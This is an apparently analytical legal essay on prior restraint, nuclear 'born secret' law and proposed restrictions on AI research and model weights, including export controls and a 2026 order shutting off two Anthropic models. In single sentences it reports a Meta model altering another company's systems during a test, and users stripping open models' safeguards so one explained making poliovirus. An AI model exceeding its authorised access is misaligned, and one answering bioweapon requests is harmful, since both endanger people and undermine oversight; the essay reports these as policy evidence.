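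Judge Robert Warren did not believe that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid "blind alleys". Missing an idea can delay people even if the idea looks elementary afterwards. Warren noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had failed to take full account of the fact that neutrons released by splitting atoms could split more atoms, and no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

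Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but the error could be corrected later. If he wrongly let it publish, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could correct. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy. He offered to appoint a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives to mediate, but the parties did not agree to it. He then barred publication of the secret technical passages.

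The comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was, so it would justify a restriction for almost any feared catastrophe. Warren wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" give a country enough information to move faster, but he went further in his formal findings, writing that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The evidence he described supports the weaker statement much better.

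In May 1979 a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Officials said someone had declassified it by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. In September another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), so no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. According to *The Progressive*, Morland's article was the cover story of its November issue.

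### The American rule and the human rights test

American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close newspapers they found malicious and scandalous. The justices allowed for a few exceptions, such as wartime reports of troop locations or the sailing dates of troop ships. Forty years later, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions on the Vietnam War. The court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

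*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, treats Stewart's words as the standard a government must meet. However, only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, and Warren more carefully described the standard as the test of two justices. Warren also distinguished the Pentagon Papers from Morland's article. The papers described events between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act applied.

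The American test for necessity is stricter than the one in human rights law. Stewart required not only a specific threat directly linked to the publication, but also near certainty of irreparable damage. The first year of the *Spycatcher* injunctions, which the Strasbourg court accepted based on a risk, would probably have failed his test. But Warren's ruling shows that a judge who is frightened enough can find near certainty in weak evidence.

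Human rights law is stricter than American law in requiring that restrictions on speech have a basis in law. American courts do strike down vague laws, and Warren considered whether the statute in this case was too vague. But he also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without any statute, because the likely harm was grave enough. Article 19 of the ICCPR would not have allowed that, because it requires restrictions to be provided by law.

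The two systems also treat the government's purpose differently. The American rule has no list of legitimate aims. Courts instead ask whether the particular harm is severe and certain enough to fall within a very narrow exception.

Proportionality has no close counterpart in the American rule on prior restraint, which depends mainly on whether the government acts before or after publication. Two of the justices who refused to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers wrote that the government might still prosecute the newspapers afterwards. American courts examine such prosecutions under separate rules. Human rights law applies the same four requirements to an injunction and to a later prison sentence, and neither is allowed if something milder would have worked. A government that never sought an injunction but threatened researchers with long prison terms would avoid much of the American rule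 but would still have to meet the human rights test.

The United States did not join the ICCPR until 1992, but the injunction against *The Progressive* would at first have met most of the treaty's requirements. The injunction rested on a public statute, served a legitimate aim and covered only specified passages of the article. The case for necessity was weaker, because a country capable of building the bomb might have worked out the same ideas itself. The discovery in the library weakened that case further. After the *Press Connection* published the letter, the government could no longer show necessity because the information was already public, which is also why the Dutch state lost the *Bluf!* case.

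### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act makes a category of information called "restricted data" secret as soon as it exists, unless officials have removed it from the category. Most government information, by contrast, becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the special nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule applies equally to a government laboratory, a private company and a student working alone. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

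It is a crime to pass on restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country or give another nation an advantage. The second condition gives little protection to an author who honestly disagrees with the government about the danger, although it appears to protect anyone who means no harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that once Warren had decided the information was dangerous, he more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to believe so.

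Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that industry could build nuclear power stations, and allowed officials to release information that no longer posed an "undue risk". Releases can be hard to reverse, which gives officials good reason to delay them. FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* describes how Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for the power to return some weapons information to the "Restricted Data" category after officials had removed it.

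### The proposal to apply the model to AI

Mark and Scher call classification a sound way to restrict dangerous AI, though they do not rank it above other policies. Under their proposal, Congress would authorise agencies to classify certain kinds of AI research, whether a university, a company or the government produced it. Publishing that research would carry consequences like those for publishing other classified information. They think classification would complement licensing the release of models, because a lab barred from releasing a dangerous model could still publish the method for building it. They compare AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, and advances in algorithms to nuclear physics.

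No American law gives an agency this power. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used as a basis for AI rules in 2023, is meant to secure supplies for national defence and has no provision for suppressing research. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute, and they expect courts to presume that any ban on publication under it is unconstitutional.

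Mark and Scher also worry that federal rulemaking is too slow for AI. Before an agency can issue an important rule, the White House may take up to 90 days to review the draft and another 90 to review the final version, with at least a month of public comment in between. Approval to collect information from companies can take 208 days. AI methods change faster than that, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. The exemption would make the rules quicker but also worse, because outside scientists could use the comment period to tell officials that a definition covers too much of their field.

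The case for classification is serious. Nobody can recall a method once it is published, and a better method may let a group with far fewer chips build a dangerous model. Even imperfect secrecy delays the spread of a method. During the Second World War, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and switched to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Their programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American result.

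The later history of nuclear weapons offers weaker support for secrecy. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, only nine states are known to have them, and there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group with one. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly, but the difficulty of obtaining uranium and plutonium probably mattered more, since even a terrorist with a perfect bomb design needs the material. AI development also needs scarce chips, though Mark and Scher acknowledge that the barriers are much lower and that a researcher can begin on a personal computer.

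Enforcement would be hard for the same reason. In 2023 an American serviceman, Jack Teixeira, posted secret military documents in online chat rooms, although he had sworn to protect them and the government controlled the systems that held them. AI methods would be harder to protect because thousands of people, many of them abroad, would know them or have them on their laptops. Prosecutors also avoid some leak cases because a trial might reveal more of the secret.

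### Bills and government requests in 2026

Two bills proposed in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 dealt with AI models but not research papers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that lawmakers proposed a "kill switch" law in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August, Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs proposed the ATOMIC Act, under which Energy Department laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks before their public release. The incidents it covers include a model generating restricted data, according to *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (KSL, 2026). The bill would thus extend nuclear secrecy to nuclear information generated by AI models without making AI research itself secret.

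Applying the law to AI may not require extending it very far. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could already apply when a model produces bomb instructions, even if it assembles them from public sources. They want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. But they ask whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can soon use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

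The government came closer to classifying a field of AI research in its dealings with AI companies over encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, carried by Geo News, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused such work in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI also stopped.

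Reuters reported that the NSA was considering further steps. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit how customers could use their models in this area. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described these steps as a directive already given that would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, and found its legal authority unclear.

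OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role because the government has an unusually strong interest in code-breaking. VandeHei called the administration's approach "smart, proactive thinking" and reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. That fear is a better argument for securing the companies' computers than for banning publication, since a thief can take unpublished results. It could justify pausing the research, but only if China would not soon reach the same results on its own. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not.

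On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave the public more information. Each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. Neither saw an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose, and withheld their methods. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

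### Defining dangerous AI research

The lawfulness of a classification statute would depend largely on how it defined the research it covered. Nuclear secrecy is tolerable as law partly because a weapon design is recognisable. But the same AI training method may improve a medical model, a chatbot and a model that helps someone attack a power grid. Mark and Scher themselves list defining terms among the chief problems an AI regulator would face. The harm from a new method may also become apparent only later, as with the multiplication technique that enabled another researcher to recreate Google's secret circuits.

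A law restricting "AI research that could endanger national security" would fail the legality test, because the phrase gives officials almost unlimited discretion and researchers little idea of what it covers. Making such research secret from the moment it is created would be worse. A doctoral student could break the law by emailing a result to her supervisor before anyone had told her that it was dangerous. A narrower law could pass the test. It might cover working methods of breaking encryption that is still in wide use, or complete instructions for evading a named biological safeguard, and apply only after an official had notified the author in writing. Researchers could obey such a law, although it would miss some dangerous results, especially those whose authors never told the government.

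### Review by people with clearances

Classification also makes it harder to check the government's claims. Warren could read sworn statements from eminent scientists on both sides, and even he declined to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions. In an AI case, the author's lawyers and witnesses might need security clearances before they could see the evidence, and the government would decide who received them.

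American law on licensing offers a usable model for review. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for when someone needs official permission to speak: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government. A classification law could adopt all four and give the first review to a body independent of the agency seeking classification. Its members would have to include AI researchers from outside the large companies, because a company is not neutral when reviewing the suppression of a rival's paper. Classification should also expire after a few months unless the government proves its case again, a time limit that the Atomic Energy Act lacks.

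### What secrecy would cost

The history of encryption shows some of what is lost when outsiders cannot examine government technology. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) describes the Clipper Chip, a device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to let agencies unlock encrypted communications. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. The NSA also secretly influenced a public standard for generating encryption keys, and the agency responsible for the standard withdrew it after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. If research on breaking encryption had been secret by law, Blaze might have needed permission from the government whose design he was criticising.

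AI safety research would face the same difficulty. Researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to defeat them, and developers can use papers on successful attacks to fix the weaknesses. A broad classification law would cover many of these papers. The public would also have to rely on companies and the government for information about AI's dangers, although both have reasons to play down some dangers and exaggerate others. Safety researchers without clearances might work on problems that someone with a clearance had already solved.

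Classification would harm foreigners most. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read what they had written. The companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign employees or reassign the research to Americans. A party to the ICESCR that copied such a rule would face problems over discrimination and international scientific cooperation.

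### Whether a classification law would pass

A law that classified AI research in general would fail the legality test because of how it defined the research it covered. Its aim would be legitimate under Article 19, at least if Congress named the harms it feared and did not simply want to keep a lead over China. The law would fail the necessity test because the government could not show what each suppressed paper would enable anyone to do. It would also be disproportionate, because it would also cover harmless and protective research, and the government could withhold particular details instead.

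A narrow law, with written notice, independent review and a short time limit, could pass the first two tests. Whether a particular order under it was necessary would depend on the paper. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction on the scale a court would look for. The encryption findings of 2026 give a government a much more specific danger to cite. An order to withhold an attack method for a few months, while operators replaced the most important systems, could be necessary and proportionate if the attack was close to practical use.

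The NSA's requests are harder to assess. The companies' pause was a restriction only if they were not free to refuse. In that case, it fails the legality test, because no published law gives the NSA power to stop private research. Protecting encryption that banks and hospitals depend on is a legitimate aim, but outsiders cannot judge whether the pause was necessary, because the companies and the government have not disclosed how serious the weaknesses are. Requiring clearances for the whole field would be disproportionate, because the companies had already withheld their methods and were warning people to switch encryption.

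## Limits on releasing model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers needed to run a trained model, and a law that kept AI research papers secret would not cover them. In January 2025 the US government adopted a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and in October 2026 China proposed its own controls. How far human rights law limits such rules depends partly on whether weights count as expression.

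### The American cases on computer code

American judges faced a similar question in the 1990s, when export rules covered encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the program or the academic paper describing it, and he sued.

Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer translates into object code, the ones and zeros that it runs. A district court held that Bernstein's paper and source code were both speech, comparing code to mathematical and musical notation, and suggested that object code was speech too. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed only about source code. The government argued that it was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed. The judges answered that cryptographers use source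 code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The court later withdrew this opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government settled before the panel ruled. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

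In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court also held that encryption source code was protected. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the source code of a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and limited expression only incidentally. Even if weights are speech, then, a government may still be able to restrict them.

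In 2024, amid reports that the Commerce Department might put export controls on AI, the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the browser maker Mozilla led a joint comment against the idea. Citing the code cases, they warned that controls on publishing weights might hinder scientific dialogue and violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US constitution. In its own submission, CDT (2024) added that the government might have to tailor its rules on open models to comply with the amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, says his case established that code is speech.

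Rozenshtein thinks this reads too much into *Bernstein*, which showed only that code can be speech. He argues that code is speech when people use it to communicate, and that people do not communicate by sending each other billions of numbers. A programmer can quickly understand the source code of a small model, but even an expert cannot tell what its weights mean by looking at them. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions, since a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, and someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation.

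Rozenshtein's argument fits the way most people use weights better than it fits research. Scientists study weights to find out how a model works, using computers to analyse numbers they could not interpret by eye, as geneticists do with DNA sequences. Rozenshtein replies that weights mainly serve to run a model, whatever else they may record. But Bernstein's program was presumably used mainly to encrypt messages, and the judges protected it because a minority of readers learned from it.

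Most of the legal writing still agrees with Rozenshtein. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats sharing weights as conduct, not speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think a licensing system for releasing models could survive even if courts did protect weights, provided it had the procedural safeguards that courts require of other licences to speak.

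### Article 19 and the right to science

Article 19 of the ICCPR gives model weights a better claim to protection than the First Amendment does, because Article 19 expressly covers information as well as ideas. Weights contain a great deal of information, even though people need a computer to extract it.

American judges also have a reason to define speech narrowly that the UN Human Rights Committee lacks, because a US government that wants to stop speech from being published faces a strong presumption against prior restraint. Under Article 19, a state can still justify a restriction by meeting the four tests, so the committee could accept that weights are information without making them impossible to control. But the padlock objection applies here too. A vial of virus contains genetic information, and nobody would call mailing it to a friend free expression. The better view is probably that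 Article 19 covers publishing weights for others to study, and that a state has more room to regulate them as a working tool.

The right to science avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether weights express anything. Under Article 15 of the ICESCR, a trained model matters as both an application of science and a research instrument. Someone using a hosted model can see its answers but usually not the internal calculations that produced them, and the company can change or withdraw the model. Businesses told CDT in interviews that frequent changes to hosted models made it hard to keep products stable. The same changes would make it hard for a scientist to repeat an experiment.

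A ban on releasing model weights would affect institutions that could never train such a model themselves, such as a university in Nairobi, much more than the company that trained it. According to an article in Just Security, training a frontier model will always be beyond the means of most governments, universities and public-interest organisations, and many of them cannot depend on hosted models alone. They will instead adapt open models to their own languages and laws.

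Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) applies when a state stops a developer from publishing weights or stops scientists from using weights that others have published. The ICESCR therefore protects access to weights more clearly than the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does, and it binds China but not the United States.

### The US control of January 2025

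The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls. In January 2025 its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed the weights of advanced AI models on the control list for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, unless their developers had published the weights. The bureau used the amount of calculation as a rough proxy for what a model could do, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

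A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other places, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could keep such weights in most countries without a licence if it met security conditions. Nearly everyone else needed a licence, and officials would start from a presumption of refusal. The bureau argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model and that the spread of copies would be hard to stop. It placed no new limits on using the same models over the internet.

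The rule exempted published weights entirely. The bureau found that, "for now", the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Small research groups used them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation tools with them. Nobody knew of an open model that had crossed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. People could also train a published model further, within limits, without making it subject to the control. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the general exemption in US export rules for widely distributed software expresses First Amendment values.

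Under the exemption, an American company could publish a model's weights to the whole world without permission, but might need a licence to send them privately to one customer in Brazil. The distinction makes sense if the aim was to protect companies' secrets from theft, since nobody needs to steal weights that are freely available. For the same reason, the bureau exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. But the rule would not have stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

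Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American innovation and the damage to relations with countries that the rule placed in a second tier. The bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing from June 2026, still describes the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two hosted models, a kind of access that the 2025 rule did not restrict.

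### China's draft of October 2026

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese export rules could affect researchers everywhere. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft list that would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

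AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to them over the internet. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls aimed partly to prevent misuse. Companies already have to register some transfers in advance while the list is in draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

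The exemption for public technology has the same gap as the one in the Haarlem case, since it does not protect a model before its release. A developer would apparently need a licence, though perhaps a simplified one, to release a new model that contains restricted technology. This requirement is a prior restraint, and how much it interferes with research will depend on how long officials take to decide and on what grounds they can refuse. By contrast, the American rule of 2025 left the decision to publish entirely to the developer.

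### The American dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole American technology this way. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would in effect have barred American businesses from using their models without a licence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) noted that there was no evidence that Moonshot had trained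 K3 on Anthropic's Mythos.

More than 230 companies and organisations, by Lawfare's count, signed an open letter against broad restrictions, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Many signatories build products on open models or sell the chips and cloud services used to run those models.

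Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement published by the company that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the strongest models for its own army and police, and publishing the weights would not affect that danger. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce those risks, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would have gained from a ban, so his opposition to one deserves some weight.

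The US government's actions have so far been milder than its rhetoric. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in October that Washington had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation and was relying on measures such as bans on government purchases. In November officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. By then, the three most used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, and a US government website had used a Chinese model to help people search proposed regulations.

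The government's voluntary framework for safety testing before release also excludes open models, covering only closed "state-of-the-art" ones, Tech Brew reported. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, finds this exclusion hard to defend. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, but publishing them would not make the new model any safer.

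### Why the timing of a restriction matters

The case for restricting weights early is that the developer cannot take them back after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses, and that users can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. MacCarthy reports that removing them sometimes takes only minutes. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered. That does not prove that the instructions would work, but the developer could no longer do anything about the model, whereas the operator of a hosted model could have blocked the user or corrected the fault.

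An order to withdraw the weights after release would also be hard to justify under the *Bluf!* judgment. But before release, a government knows least about what people will do with the model. Testing can reduce that uncertainty, so a short delay for testing is easier to defend than a ban based on the model's size or country of origin.

MacCarthy thinks a ban could still work after release, because most people get weights from a few websites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law can reach those companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints. Such a ban would deter businesses and casual users, but it would do less to stop a determined group, which needs only one copy and a server abroad. MacCarthy accepts that the United States would need other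 countries' help, especially China's.

How much an early restriction achieves depends on the marginal risk, and so on how soon someone else will publish an equally capable model. In 2025 closed models seemed to have a substantial lead. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel from before the release of Kimi K3, put the best open models about 15 per cent behind closed ones in performance and predicted that the gap would narrow. By July 2026 Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier, and Amodei thought that distillation could bring China within "a few months" of it. A percentage gap on a set of tests is hard to convert into months, and Amodei was describing Chinese AI as a whole, including unpublished models. Still, an American ban on releasing a particular model's weights would now probably delay public access to equally capable weights by months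 rather than years.

Delaying a release by a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks of a warning. Amodei fears that biology is different, because capable models might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. A three-month delay would give defenders little of the time they need, although it would still postpone the added danger.

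A ban on releasing model weights would prevent research, which counts against it. Some of that research is protective, since outside scientists look for dangerous behaviour in open models and develop safeguards. The signatories of the industry letter go further and claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks that testing models before release should settle the question. His position fits the necessity test better, because the answer could differ between a model that finds software flaws and one that designs viruses.

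### A worked example with invented numbers

The case for a ban depends on how much danger publication would add and how long a ban would delay it. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model's weights would add a yearly chance *p* of a catastrophe that kills two million people. Suppose also that an equally capable model will be freely available after *m* months whatever the government does. A ban would then remove the added danger for *m* months.

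Suppose also that the ban costs 40 lives at the start, because researchers abandon useful projects, and another 40 for each year it lasts, through slower medical research and security flaws that nobody finds. For small values of *p*, the expected number of lives saved is:

(*m* ÷ 12) × (2,000,000 × *p* − 40) − 40

| Added yearly chance of catastrophe | Equal model in 3 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
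|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −45 | −60 | −80 |
| 1 in 25,000 | −30 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 120 | 280 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 450 | 1,920 | 3,880 |

If the added chance is below 1 in 50,000 a year, the ban causes more deaths than it prevents, however long it lasts. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the ban prevents as many deaths as it causes at three months, and if it is 1 in 1,000, at about a week. The length of the delay therefore determines whether the ban saves lives overall only when the chance is in the middle of the range. People who disagree about a ban may agree about how soon a rival model will arrive but differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the danger, which nobody has measured.

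The calculation assumes that the ban works. If half the dangerous users could get the model anyway, a danger of 1 in 10,000 would effectively become 1 in 20,000, and the ban would need eight months to break even instead of three. But if an agreement with China meant the equivalent model arrived after two years instead of three months, a ban that worked would save 280 people instead of none.

A finding that a ban prevents more harm than it does would not satisfy the necessity test, because assuming a large enough danger would justify almost any ban, as with Judge Warren's "disparity of risk". The state would need evidence for its estimate, such as a capability evaluation in which people without expert training used the model to do something dangerous that they could not do with models already available. The opposite finding is more useful legally, because a state can hardly call a ban necessary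 if it does more harm than it prevents on every plausible estimate.

### How the measures fare

The 2025 US export control would have passed the legality test, because the bureau published it with a numerical threshold and companies could ask for an official ruling on whether a model was covered. Its main aim, keeping dangerous models from terrorists and hostile armies, was legitimate. There was a reasonable case that the control was necessary for the closed models it covered, because a single theft could do lasting damage, although the bureau judged danger by a model's size without examining what each model could do. The control was also mostly proportionate, since it did not restrict publication or internet access. Refusing a licence to a university in a country outside the favoured group would have required a stronger reason than the university's location.

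China's draft, to which the ICESCR applies, is harder to judge. Its legality depends on how precisely the final list defines terms such as "core technology". Preventing misuse would be a legitimate aim under the treaty, but keeping valuable technology out of foreign hands probably would not. Nobody can say yet whether the controls are necessary, because that depends on which models officials hold back and why. The exemptions for public technology and internet access make the draft more proportionate, but slow or unpredictable licensing of new open-weight releases would undo much of that.

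A US ban on Chinese open-weight models would probably have a legal basis in export or sanctions law, though its legality would depend on the order's wording. National security would be a legitimate aim, but protecting American companies from cheaper competitors would not. As Amodei argues, the ban would mainly stop law-abiding businesses and scientists from using weights that attackers could still download, so it would fail the necessity test. It would also be disproportionate while the government exempts open models from its own safety tests, because testing them would be less restrictive and more likely to find a real danger. The proposed disclosure rule would be much easier to justify because everyone could still use the models.

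An order delaying the release of one model could pass all four tests if a published law provided for it. The government would have to show through testing that the weights would give people a specific dangerous ability they could not already get. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as giving the weights to vetted researchers first or asking the developer to remove the dangerous capability. Another article in Just Security recommends judging open models one by one, because blanket export controls would force developers to check every user and would do little to prevent domestic misuse. The order should end once an equally capable model is freely available, because it would then restrict the developer without protecting anyone.

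## The US order that shut off two Anthropic models, June 2026

A government can rarely recall model weights that people have already downloaded, but it can cut off a hosted model at any time. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. The order was binding and carried penalties, unlike the request to cut the H5N1 papers, so it was clearly a restriction in the legal sense.

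### From the release to the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

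At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for all users that night. Its other models stayed available.

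Eleven days later, a customer sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

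Anthropic negotiated instead. Fortune (2026) reported that its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic met their security concerns. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

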